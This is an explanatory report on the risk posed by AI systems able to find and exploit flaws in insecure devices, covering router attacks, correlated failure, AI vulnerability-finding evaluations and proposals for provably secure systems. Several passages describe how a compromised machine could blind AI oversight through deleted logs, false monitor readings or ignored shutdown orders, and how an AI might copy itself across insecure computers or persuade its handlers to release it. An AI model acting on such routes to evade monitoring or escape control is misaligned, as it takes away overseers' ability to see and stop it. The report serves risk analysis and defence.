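# Advanced AI and Insecure Devices: The Risk, and What Secure Devices Would Require

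## The argument and the terms it rests on

Computer security is the practice of keeping computers under the control of the people entitled to control them. These computers include laptops, phones and servers, as well as less visible ones inside routers, medical pumps and the controllers that open valves in a water plant. Nearly all of them contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider take over the machine. Criminals and intelligence services have exploited these mistakes for decades.

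AI systems have begun to find and exploit such mistakes themselves. These systems run on the same flawed machines, and so do the tools people use to monitor them and, if necessary, switch them off. Several researchers have concluded that the combination of capable AI and insecure machines could end in catastrophe, and that the machines need to be repaired or replaced because AI behaving well cannot be the only safeguard.

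### A home router as the example

In this report, a device is any machine that runs software, including its chips and its firmware (the low-level software that the maker builds in). A home router, for example, has a processor, memory, an operating system and usually a web page where the owner changes the settings.

Suppose that this page takes a user name and copies it into a 64-byte slot in memory without checking its length. A visitor who sends 200 bytes overwrites the memory next to the slot. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the device should not allow. So far the visitor can probably do no more than crash the router. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability. To build one, the attacker has to learn what lies next to the slot and then choose the extra 136 bytes so that the router runs the attacker's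 instructions instead of crashing. A person or an AI system may be good at finding vulnerabilities and poor at building exploits, though people often treat the two as one step.

A flaw is a zero-day if no fix exists when someone finds or uses it. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability, in this case a line or two of code that rejects long names. It protects a router only once someone has installed it, and many routers will never get one. Makers stop releasing updates for hardware at its "end of life", as the FBI (2025) warned, and routers from 2010 or earlier have probably reached that point. Criminals were taking over such routers through flaws that had long been public. Some of the routers also had remote administration turned on, which opens the settings page to the internet. This is a configuration weakness that the owner can fix by changing a setting. *The oldest gadget in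 your house could be your home network's biggest security hole* (Paul, 2026) extends the warning to smart devices in general, since one neglected gadget puts the whole home network at risk. The installed base is all the devices and software already in use, as opposed to those being produced now.

In April 2026 the US Justice Department announced an operation against a network of home and small-office routers that a unit of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had taken over. The unit used the routers to tamper with the Domain Name System, the directory that turns a name such as a bank's web address into the number of the machine to contact. An attacker who controls that lookup on a router can send the people using it to a machine of the attacker's choosing, even if their own laptops are secure. According to *US Thwarts DNS Hijacking Network Controlled by Russian APT28 Hackers* in Infosecurity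 Magazine, the American part of the network spanned more than 23 states, and the group had been exploiting router flaws since 2024 to collect the login details of people it was interested in.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Suppose the maker promises that only the owner can change the router's settings. The trusted computing base for that promise consists of the processor, the start-up code, the operating system, the password check and the mechanism that accepts updates only from the maker. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* describes the TCB as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a security policy. "Trusted" here means that the owner has to rely on these parts, whether or not anyone has examined them.

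### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems, the means of overseeing them and essential services all depend on insecure devices.
2. AI systems can find and exploit the flaws in these devices at scale.
3. Some AI systems will do so, because people direct them to, because they pursue aims of their own, or because they overreach in carrying out a task.
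4. The resulting break-ins could add up to a catastrophe that is hard to reverse.
5. Making devices secure would remove much of this danger, and it is achievable.

The first four premises together describe a danger. If any one of them is false, the danger largely goes away or becomes a different one. The fifth premise proposes a remedy and combines two claims, that secure devices would help and that the world can have them. A reader may well accept the danger and still think the world's devices cannot be made secure.

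Premise 1 is supported by a public record of break-ins, many of them involving routers. According to *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (FBI, 2026), the GRU was seeking military, government and critical infrastructure information. In March 2026 the FBI estimated that one criminal service, SocksEscort, had sold access to about 369,000 compromised devices since 2020. Takedowns have not ended the problem. *Russian hackers exploiting vulnerable internet routers, NSA warns* (Betz, 2026) reported that, three months after the operation against the GRU's network, US agencies were warning that Russian government hackers were still getting into business and infrastructure networks through vulnerable routers. *FBI Warns of Russian Cyber Campaign Targeting Vulnerable Routers* (CircleID) attributes this later activity to a different Russian service, the FSB. These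 cases establish that common devices are insecure and can give attackers a way into important networks. They provide little evidence about the computers on which AI systems and their overseers rely, so that part of premise 1 needs separate evidence.

Testing premise 2 requires measuring how many flaws AI systems find in software that people use, how many they turn into working exploits, what this costs, and how much human help it takes. Success against a maintained product is stronger evidence than success in a contest. The evidence for premise 3 comes from records of criminal and state misuse, experiments in which AI systems act against their instructions, and incidents in which a system went beyond its task. Any one of these routes is enough to make the premise true, so a critic has to rule out all of them.

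Premise 4 has the least direct evidence, because no such catastrophe has happened. Past outages and self-spreading malware show how far damage can spread and how long repairs take, but it is an inference that the damage could become hard to reverse. Premise 5 depends on what patches, safer programming languages, proofs and better chips have achieved in practice, how fast owners replace old equipment, and how much an attacker can do without exploiting any flaw, for instance by deceiving an employee.

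### Why safety from AGI would require safety from cyberattack

An early statement of the case came from the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that studies emerging technologies. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) argued that the world must be safe against cyberattack before it can be safe against artificial general intelligence (AGI). They used the term to mean AI that exceeds human beings in all intellectual tasks.

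The argument for securing devices against AGI rests on two reasons. The first is almost a matter of logic, since today's cyberattacks are a small subset of what an AGI could do, and a defence against everything an AGI might try must therefore cover them too. This reason is not enough by itself, because someone might make AGI safe by building it so that it has no motive to attack. The second reason answers that objection. Even if the first AGI is kept in an impenetrable box, the knowledge of how to build one will spread, and some people will build their own and let them loose. Those AGIs will come across vulnerable systems, discover the flaws and invent attacks. The only remaining limit on them will be other systems' enforcement of agreed rules, and that enforcement can be no stronger than the security of the machines it runs on.

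The argument depends on whether AGI spreads. If its first builders could stop everyone else from building it, the security of the world's routers would matter much less. Peterson and colleagues reject that outcome as a benevolent dictatorship at best. They want many AI systems that serve many people and check one another, somewhat as the branches of a government do under a constitution, and such checks also need computers that a rival cannot take over. A reader who rejects this political vision can still accept the point about proliferation.

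Duettmann, Miller and Peterson call the foundations of today's software "insecurable", and they argue this more fully in their later book, *Gaming the Future*. They mean that the fault lies in the architecture, so no amount of repair to individual programs will cure it. They claim that perfect walls are easy to build in computing, since processors can keep one program out of another's memory and modern encryption is close to unbreakable. But programs have to cooperate, which requires holes in the walls, and mainstream systems make the holes far too large. A program usually runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. A routine that only needs to sort a list can therefore delete every file its user owns, and so can anyone who finds a flaw in the routine. Patching removes that flaw but leaves the excess permission in place for the next one.

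That is a strong claim, and partly an empirical one. If defenders with good tools could remove nearly all of a program's flaws, an attacker could do much less with its excess permissions. The paper instead favors designs that give each program only the permissions its current task requires, such as object capabilities, which it traces to the 1960s.

Peterson and colleagues give economic reasons why hardly anyone uses these old techniques. Trillions of dollars' worth of software is built on the present foundations. A young company gains little from unusual security, because attackers go after bigger targets and a firm that follows the same practices as everybody else can expect to escape notice. By the time it is big enough to be a target, it can afford to manage its insecurity without fixing it. They think a security mechanism that reduces performance by even 3% is unlikely to be widely adopted.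 They also predict that after a great breach, organisations will spend more on the accepted practices that have just failed, since an emergency is a bad time to try something that looks experimental. They therefore favour gradually building secure systems inside the existing ones until the old ones can be discarded.

They argued that the present arrangement had survived because states were developing the most sophisticated attacks but mostly holding them back, while everyone else depended on skilled people to find flaws and write exploits. This explanation bears directly on premise 2. They expected attack software that discovers new vulnerabilities while in contact with its target, thought it likely to arrive before AGI, and did not think existing systems would survive it. *Gaming the Future* went further and declared that automation had already removed the bottleneck of human attention.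 The claim referred to a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a program found and exploited unknown flaws by itself. It also included a scenario by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an AI system copies itself across insecure computers. One contest was thin support for so large a claim at the time, but the prediction can be tested against AI systems of the 2020s.

### Proof as the proposed answer

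The 2017 paper by Peterson and colleagues points to formal security, the remedy that others took up. To the degree that a system is formally secure, they wrote, its security does not depend on the attacker's intelligence. Their example was seL4, an operating-system core with a machine-checked proof. They also listed threats that such a proof does not rule out, including a trap door built into the chip at the factory.

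In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) centre their programme on proof. Their argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem. Let *T* be a set of axioms describing a device and *φ* a safety property, such as "nobody gains access without valid credentials". By the theorem, if *φ* holds in every situation that satisfies *T*, then a proof of *φ* from *T* exists. So if no proof exists, some situation that fits the description violates *φ*. A sufficiently capable AI may find that situation, and a malicious one will use it.

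A real computer has finitely many states, so the theorem is hardly needed. Some of these are starting states, and some are bad states, in which an intruder has control. If a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting state to a bad state, that chain is an attack. If there is no such chain, the complete list of reachable states contains no bad state, and the list is a proof that no attack exists.

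A property that nobody has yet proved may still hold, although one for which no proof exists can fail. Even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, too many for anyone to prove a property by listing them all, and a shorter proof may or may not be within reach. Tegmark and Omohundro grant that infrastructure might in theory be safe without a written proof, but they argue that people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence, and a clever adversary can manufacture both. That seems right, though it supports proof as the best kind of assurance and does not show that everything unproved will break.

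Their more practical point is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. A verifier for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. People could therefore let an AI system they do not trust write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, which states exactly what the program must and must not do. They would keep control of the checker and have the final say over the specification. If the checker is sound, even an unreliable or hostile author cannot get a false theorem past it. The guarantee still depends on the checker, the specification, the hardware and the accuracy of the mathematical description, any of which can be wrong. The 2023 paper acknowledged that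 AI able to verify code automatically at the scale it proposed did not yet exist.

For Peterson and her co-authors, a secure device is one that an intruder cannot take over. Tegmark and Omohundro also want the hardware to refuse to run any program without a proof of compliance, under a global standard. They expect that powerful AI will have to be built as verified ordinary code instead of neural networks, the trained webs of numbers behind current systems. Premise 5 does not require any of what Tegmark and Omohundro add.

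They also disagree about whether a confined AGI could talk its handlers into releasing it. Peterson and her co-authors find this implausible, though they cannot rule it out. Tegmark and Omohundro expect persuasion, bribery and blackmail to work, so they want hardware to restrict the orders any small group of people can give. If Tegmark and Omohundro are right, secure devices would remove less of the danger than Peterson and her co-authors hoped.

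### Three questions that share a name

People use "AI security" for at least three problems. A developer has to guard its secrets, above all the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. If the weights are stolen or leaked, the developer loses control of the model. Tegmark and Omohundro recount that the weights of a powerful language model leaked within a week after Meta gave academic researchers access to it. A developer also has to protect its models from manipulation, for example by users who word a request so that the model drops its restrictions. Finally, somebody has to protect the world's devices from AI systems, no matter who built those systems or who is directing them. The five premises concern this last problem.

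The developer's problems overlap with the problem of insecure devices. A stolen or manipulated model is one way premise 3 could come true, and a developer's own servers are devices too. But solving the developer's problems would not make other devices secure. Even if a laboratory guarded its weights perfectly and built a model that nobody could mislead, the router with the unchecked 64-byte slot would still be vulnerable to an AI system built by someone else.

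## What depends on insecure devices

Home and office routers like those the GRU took over carry all kinds of traffic, now including people's questions to AI systems. Suppose a hospital pharmacist opens an AI assistant in a web browser and asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. Her question passes through at least seven layers of hardware and software, though to her it seems to go straight to the AI. Someone who controls any one of those layers can interfere.

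### One question, seven layers

| Layer | What it does for the pharmacist | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop or phone | Takes in her question and displays the answer | Read the question, change the answer on the screen, use her account |
| Network equipment | Passes the encrypted message along | Block the message, or steer the laptop to a false site |
| Web server | Decrypts the message, checks her account, hands the question on | Read many customers' conversations, steal access keys |
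| Cloud management software | Decides which machine runs what, and who may give orders | Start, copy, alter or delete whole servers |
| Operating system | Divides a server's memory, files and chips among programs | Read or change any program on the server, including the model |
| Firmware | Starts the server and loads the operating system | Tamper with the operating system before it starts, and survive a reinstallation |
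| Accelerator chip | Does the arithmetic that produces the answer | Read the weights in the chip's memory, or falsify the results |

Whoever controls a lower layer of a machine can generally override the layers above it. A flawless operating system doesn't protect the user if the firmware loads a tampered copy instead. The trusted computing base for even a modest promise, such as "nobody else will see this question", therefore includes nearly every row of the table.

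Network equipment is a partial exception. The browser encrypts the question, so a hijacked router can block it but normally cannot read it. The browser also warns the user about a false site unless the site has a valid certificate, the digital document that confirms a site's identity. But this protection depends on the companies that issue certificates. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, one Indian issuer, eMudhra, had used a cryptographic key so weak that it may have put people across the internet at risk.

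Each layer contains a great deal of code. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, put the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that many servers run, at over 20 million lines. Any one server runs only part of the kernel, because much of it consists of drivers for hardware the server does not have. But if a server used only a tenth of those lines, and one line in 100,000 held a mistake that an attacker could exploit, the server would still have 20 such mistakes.

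An attacker could also take a different route from the pharmacist's. Ladish and Heim point out that the paper describing GPT-3, an early large language model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models. A malicious browser plug-in on one of those laptops could steal source code. Ladish and Heim consider it hard but feasible to protect an AI project from ordinary criminals, and extremely difficult to protect one from a state.

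Some of these layers are newer software written specifically for AI, and they seem no more secure than the rest. Google's threat researchers counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Of the 2026 vulnerabilities, 212 were in serving software, which loads a model and answers requests to it. Nearly a quarter of those involved either an interface that requires no password or a way to make the server fetch data for an attacker. Such flaws can let an attacker get past the firewall or steal a copy of the model.

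Attackers had exploited only a few of the AI-related flaws. One was in LiteLLM, a gateway companies use to access several models, and it let attackers take over the host machine and steal access keys. The affected programs are mostly ones that companies use to run or access models themselves. The leading developers keep much of their own infrastructure private, so the figures are at best indirect evidence about them.

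Thieves are trying to steal access to AI models. The security firm VulnCheck runs decoy servers and records what intruders request from them. *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that VulnCheck first saw attempts to steal AI access keys in May 2026 and had logged 1,756 by November. A key is a long password that a customer's program sends to the AI company. A thief can use it to run the model in the customer's name, but does not get the model's weights. Many attempts relied on flaws that let an outsider read a file on the server without running any code there, so even a fairly mild flaw in a web server can expose an AI account.

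The attacks that Google and VulnCheck recorded hit the upper layers. Much less is public about firmware and accelerator chips. One anonymous reader who replied to Ladish and Heim recalled that two large technology companies ran custom firmware on most of their chipsets, network cards and hard disks but trusted AMD and Intel for the processors. If this account is typical, even rich companies don't check deeply enough to find a back door in the chip itself.

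### AI systems and the people overseeing them

A model is stored as a very large file on the servers that run it. An intruder with enough access can copy the file, and the developer cannot recall the copy. An intruder could also change the model's weights or, more simply, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every question. The pharmacist's assistant might then favour one company's drugs. Or the intruder could corrupt the data the model reads. If the assistant looks up drug interactions in a database that someone has edited, it will give a dangerous answer even though the model itself is working correctly.

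Oversight of AI systems is exposed in much the same way, because most of it is also software. Anyone with full control of a machine can delete lines from its logs, and an intruder who controls the operating system can skip the permission checks it enforces. A monitor can check only the AI system's actions that the machine reports to it. A shutdown order works only if some program receives it and acts on it.

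In November 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were breaking into the controllers that regulate commercial refrigeration. The intruders could change the temperature and also leave staff unable to see it, which the agencies called a "denial-of-view condition", according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). People supervising an AI system through a compromised server could likewise be unable to see what the system is doing. They might be even worse off if the server showed them false but reassuring readings, since a blank display would at least alert them.

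The obvious precaution is to keep the logs and the monitor on a separate machine that the AI system cannot reach. This helps, but the separate machine often runs the same operating system, with the same undiscovered flaws. Cutting power to the AI system requires no software, but it works only if people notice in time that they should do it, and if no copy of the system is running elsewhere.

Specialists take seriously the possibility that an AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what the field should do first. Working out how such an attack might happen ranked fifth among the most cost-effective projects. The paper discloses that several authors work for or own companies that sell AI security services, and the ranking shows experts' concern,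 not how often such attacks occur. A survey is hardly needed to show that logs, permissions and shutdown orders depend on the devices, since that follows from what they are.

### Shared parts and correlated failure

Power, water, hospitals and banks run on similar components. The refrigeration controllers in the US warning are used in healthcare, chemical plants, food and transport, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*. Oracle's software runs many banks, airlines and hospitals, and the company released 3,561 security fixes in 2026, up from 1,379 the year before, as NDTV reports in *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them*. Lee (2026) writes in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* that even systems thought to run on a custom-built platform will almost certainly include common libraries, the ready-made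 code that programmers reuse.

Reusing software saves a lot of work, but it can make many systems fail at once, which engineers call correlated failure. If 1,000 water plants each wrote their own control software, and each had a 1% chance in any year of having an exploitable flaw, about ten plants would be open to attack in a typical year. The chance of even 30 being open at once would be below one in a million. If all 1,000 instead used the same library, with the same 1% chance of a flaw, no plant would be open to attack in 99 years out of 100, and all of them would be in the remaining year. The average would still be ten a year, but the shared library could produce a national emergency, which separate software almost never would.

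The attacker's costs follow a similar pattern. An attack on *n* victims costs *F* + *cn*, where *F* is the cost of preparing the method and *c* is the cost of using it on each victim. A saboteur wrecking 700 supermarket freezers by hand has a small *F* and a large *c*, since each shop requires another journey and break-in and adds to the risk of arrest. A working exploit may be expensive to build, but sending it to one more address costs almost nothing.

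In October 2026 someone sabotaged the freezers of about 700 French shops. MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that the intruders took over the controllers and raised the temperature in the middle of the night. They also attacked several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. The attack on the shops caused several fires and tens of millions of euros in food losses, according to TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* (2026). France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iranian officials called the accusation "baseless and biased", according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). Whoever was responsible probably could not have reached 700 shops in person.

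Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) describes the Dixell XWEB, a controller that French investigators found among the compromised equipment. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in one model, the XWEB EVO. One of them lets an outsider take complete control of the device with a single request and no password. VulnCheck's decoys caught the first attempt to exploit the flaws 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US government's database. VulnCheck believes these attempts came from opportunists unconnected with the French attacks. The manufacturer, Copeland, has issued no fixes for the device since March 2026.

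A maker can write one patch for a million devices, but somebody has to install it on each of them, so the defender's work grows with the number of devices while the attacker's does not. When researchers found weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, some government offices took their sites offline because they doubted that they could patch them before they were attacked.

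A flaw in a common library may give attackers a way into many devices, but not necessarily into every device that contains the library. Two products may use the library differently, so that an attacker can reach the flaw in one but not the other. Versions, settings and firewalls also vary. Attackers therefore still have to find out which devices they can use the flaw to enter.

### How old the world's devices are

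There appears to be no official count of the world's devices, or of the share that their makers no longer support. Estimates of the total come mostly from market-research firms, which count different things. The available measurements are partial, but they suggest that the unsupported share is large.

In India, Windows 10 accounted for about 41% of web traffic from Windows desktops in September 2026, according to figures from the analytics firm StatCounter reported by NDTV. Microsoft now provides security fixes for Windows 10 only to users who enrol in an extended programme, which costs nearly 6,000 rupees for the first year and doubles in price each year after that. Some users will have enrolled, so 41% is an upper limit on the unprotected share of that traffic. About one in five Android devices browsing the web in India ran Android 12 or older, versions that no longer get Google's critical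 system fixes. StatCounter counts only machines that browse the web, so its figures leave out routers, pumps and factory controllers, which are probably older.

Industrial and medical equipment becomes less secure with age, even when its owners maintain it. Lee explains that the makers often certify such a system to work only with a defined set of software, which the owner cannot easily change. A hospital may know about a flaw in a scanner, have a fix for the underlying operating system, and still be unable to install it. In other cases, the supplier has stopped supporting the product. Lee works for Cisco, which sells the firewalls he recommends for equipment that cannot be patched, but his account of certification does not depend on that recommendation.

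There are better figures for the number of known flaws. Since 1999, the CVE system has given each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 48,150 new entries in 2025 and 97,664 in 2026 by the morning of 14 November, and that VulnCheck's tally had reached 100,222 the day before. The number had therefore at least doubled with six weeks of the year left. The increase surprised professionals. At mid-year, the incident-response association FIRST expected about 66,000 for 2026, and *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) notes that this was already more than 46% above FIRST's original forecast.

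Most of these flaws had probably been in products for some time before people with AI tools went looking for them, so the increase does not mean that software became twice as bad in a year. More organisations can now issue identifiers, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, attributes part of the rise to that change. Few published flaws are known to have been exploited. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that the flaws newly known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026 amounted to 1.4% of those published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Google's researchers, who count differently, put the share at 0.23%.

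For premise 1, the counts show only that ordinary products had far more undiscovered flaws than anyone's records suggested, and that the supply had not run out by late 2026. When failures are correlated, a very small share of these flaws is enough, because one flaw in a hundred thousand can matter more than all the others if it is in a widely used library.

### Separation and manual control

Engineers who run critical plants often object that their equipment is not on the internet, or that staff can operate it by hand if the computers fail. Both claims are true of some sites.

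Separation between industrial equipment and other networks tends to break down over time. Lee describes temporary links that contractors install to move data or make a quick repair, and that then stay for years. Even data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction, fail to protect a plant once staff find a way around them. An attacker who gets into an organisation's internal network can also reach machines that never face the internet. Some operators never separated their equipment at all. Chaire Raoul-Dandurand (2026), a research group at the Université du Québec à Montréal, notes that Canada's cyber agency recorded three attacks in October 2025 through industrial controls that anyone could reach online. These cases cannot show what fraction of the world's plants is properly isolated, because well-isolated plants rarely appear in such reports.

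Manual control has a better record. In December 2025 attackers disabled communications and remote control at more than 30 Polish renewable energy sites during severe winter weather, yet the country's electricity and heat supply continued, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland's energy infrastructure*. When intruders interfered with refrigeration for France's blood service, staff noticed the rise in temperature and corrected it before it caused serious harm. However, TechRadar also mentions an attack that put a British power plant out of action for several days in August 2026.

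In the Polish and French cases, the trouble was limited and people who knew the equipment could get to it quickly. Neither case showed whether a country could run hundreds of plants by hand for weeks while telephones and fuel deliveries were also disrupted. The objection is therefore a reason to expect less damage from a single attack on a well-staffed service, but it applies much less to AI systems, which customers mostly reach over the internet and nobody can operate by hand.

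## How well AI systems find and exploit flaws

Peterson and colleagues did not expect today's devices to survive once attackers no longer needed skilled people to find flaws. Premise 2 is that AI systems can now do that work at scale.

The claim covers four separate abilities: finding a flaw, proving it is real, building an exploit, and carrying the intrusion through a network. The earlier example of the home router and its unchecked 64-byte slot introduced the first and third. An attacker could prove that flaw is real by, for instance, producing a user name that crashes the router on demand. After the exploit works, the attacker has to move from the router to the machines behind it, collecting passwords and permissions until they reach something worth stealing or breaking.

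By December 2026 there was strong evidence that AI systems can find flaws, prove they are real and build exploits for them, even in products that skilled people maintain. The evidence on intrusions was weaker, because the best public tests had nobody defending the network.

### Two contests

*Gaming the Future* relied on DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, which used small programs written for the contest. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, used 54 million lines of real code in which the organisers had planted flaws. The finalists' systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. Planting flaws let the organisers count how many the systems missed, but planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of review. The contestants also did not have to break into anything.

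### Finding flaws and proving them real

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release, largely because of its skill at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe their tests of the model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed at possible vulnerabilities and ran the program to check its guesses. Many copies worked at once on different files, and another copy then reviewed their reports and discarded the trivial ones.

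The oldest flaw the model found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost under $50, but the cost of the whole search is a fairer measure because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. That search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested for years by feeding it millions of random files and watching for crashes.

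Memory errors like these are unusually easy to prove, because a checking tool can monitor a running program and alert when it accesses memory it should not. Anthropic's team once sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all were real. Logic flaws don't trigger these alerts. If a login page lets people in without a password, the program may still be using memory correctly, and someone has to understand what the page is for to recognize the flaw. Carlini and colleagues think Mythos Preview finds logic flaws reliably too, but concede that they cannot check those reports nearly as well.

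Anthropic claimed thousands of zero-days. Outsiders could verify few of them at the time, because more than 99% were still unpatched and Anthropic was withholding the details. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. That is a good sign, though Anthropic paid the reviewers and sent them the reports that looked most serious.

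Results on old flaws also call for caution, because a model may have read about those flaws during training. Carlini and colleagues noticed Mythos Preview referring to published walkthroughs when they gave it some known Linux flaws, so they rely mainly on flaws that nobody had reported before. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system of more than 100 AI agents that found 96% of the flaws Microsoft had confirmed over five years in one Windows component, and 100% in another. The system also found all 21 flaws planted in a test program, with no false alarms. That result is more convincing because the program was private. Microsoft's system found new flaws as well, including four critical ones in Windows.

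The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and could not tell how much of this was new with Mythos Preview. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving defenders up to $100 million in free use of the model through its Project Glasswing, so the increase may reflect how much people were spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

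Results from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, support the same conclusion. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one more low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools. This helps correct Anthropic's account of a sudden leap. But it does little to weaken premise 2, because it implies that cheaper and more widely available models could already find most of what there was to find.

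Stenberg has also argued that many flaws found with AI are exotic and hard to use in an attack. He is probably right about many of them. Carlini and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could easily exploit the FFmpeg flaw, and according to VulnCheck, attackers exploit only a percent or two of published flaws. However, some weak flaws become useful in combination. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview chain low-severity flaws into serious exploits when they tried it on their own software.

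### Forescout's study of ten network stacks

Most of these results come from the companies that built the models and concern well-known software with public source code. A study by Forescout, which sells security for connected devices, is more relevant to the equipment that premise 1 is about. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes the study, which appeared in November 2026. The researchers tested what generally available models could do on a small budget. They examined ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network, in versions used by industrial, medical and network equipment. They had the source code for some stacks, but for others only the compiled program, which a chip runs and people cannot easily read.

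The researchers combined Claude models with ordinary security tools in three stages. First, code scanners flagged suspicious patterns using 32 rules that the team had drawn from its own earlier investigations and then refined. AI agents then examined each flagged spot to judge whether an attacker could reach and exploit it. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, with researchers guiding it where necessary.

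The process produced 362 initial findings, or 312 after the team removed duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of the 312 as vulnerabilities, a little under a third. Of the 99, 66 were new, and the team rated 52% of the new ones as high or critical in severity. The other 33 were among 82 known flaws that the team used as a benchmark, so the system missed 49 of the known flaws, or 60%.

The system's high miss rate is a weakness for defenders, and it also suggests that many flaws remain. If the system missed unknown flaws at the same rate as known ones, the 66 new flaws it found would be about 40% of roughly 164, leaving nearly 100 in the same ten stacks. This is a rough estimate, and the true number remaining would be higher if the models' training data included descriptions of some of the known flaws, or if the flaws people found years ago were the easy ones to find.

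Automated inspection of the code cost $935. Including estimated spending on the tests that ran the software, the models cost about $1,200 to $2,300, or roughly $18 to $35 for each new flaw. Human labor was the larger expense, because about 10 hours of automated analysis led to some 80 hours of human validation, or about 15 minutes for each of the 312 candidates. An attacker could probably spend less time on validation, because he needs only one flaw that works and can ignore the doubtful ones.

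Forescout's *Project Memoria* summarises an earlier investigation in which the company's researchers spent about nine months analysing code by hand. That investigation lasted 18 months in all and found 97 flaws in 14 stacks. The new study's 90 hours exclude the time spent writing the rules, preparing the test environments and refining the instructions to the agents. The new study also covered seven stacks that Forescout had examined before. The true saving in effort is therefore smaller than the difference between nine months and 90 hours suggests, but anyone who reuses the finished system on more stacks avoids most of the preparation.

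The system did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic. It had more trouble with logic or design flaws, such as a value that should be random but is predictable. Compiled programs were also harder than source code, because the tools first had to reconstruct readable code, which could introduce errors and false alarms. Inspecting compiled programs cost about six times as much as inspecting source code and took roughly twice as long. Since most device makers keep their source code private, an outsider usually has to inspect the compiled program, though even the higher price would be cheap for a criminal group.

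One of the compiled programs came from a wireless access point whose maker had gone out of business, leaving no company to write patches for it. The system found seven more flaws specific to that device, including an administrator login that the owner cannot change.

Forescout counted confirmed flaws and did not claim a working exploit for each.

### Building exploits

Mythos Preview made its clearest advance in building exploits. Anthropic had given Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and in several hundred attempts the model produced only two working exploits. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment and partly succeeded 29 more times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the program, so none of the 181 would have been enough to take over a user's computer.

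Carlini and colleagues also report success against complete systems. The model found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and built an exploit that gives an outsider full control of certain file servers without a password. No person helped after the initial request, though the task was easier because the usual protections did not apply to that code. In another exercise, the team gave the model 100 known Linux flaws. It classified 40 as potentially exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

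The model found flaws in Linux that an outsider could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of protection. Its successful Linux exploits all required the attacker to have an account on the machine already. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which only make an attacker's work tedious will lose much of their value against AI, while hard barriers will keep theirs.

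University researchers have since built tests that measure only exploit building, by giving the model a known flaw to turn into an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two of them. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and leaves V8's own sandbox switched on. A program checks 16 intermediate steps, so no person has to judge the result. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model using the same tools gained full control with any of them.

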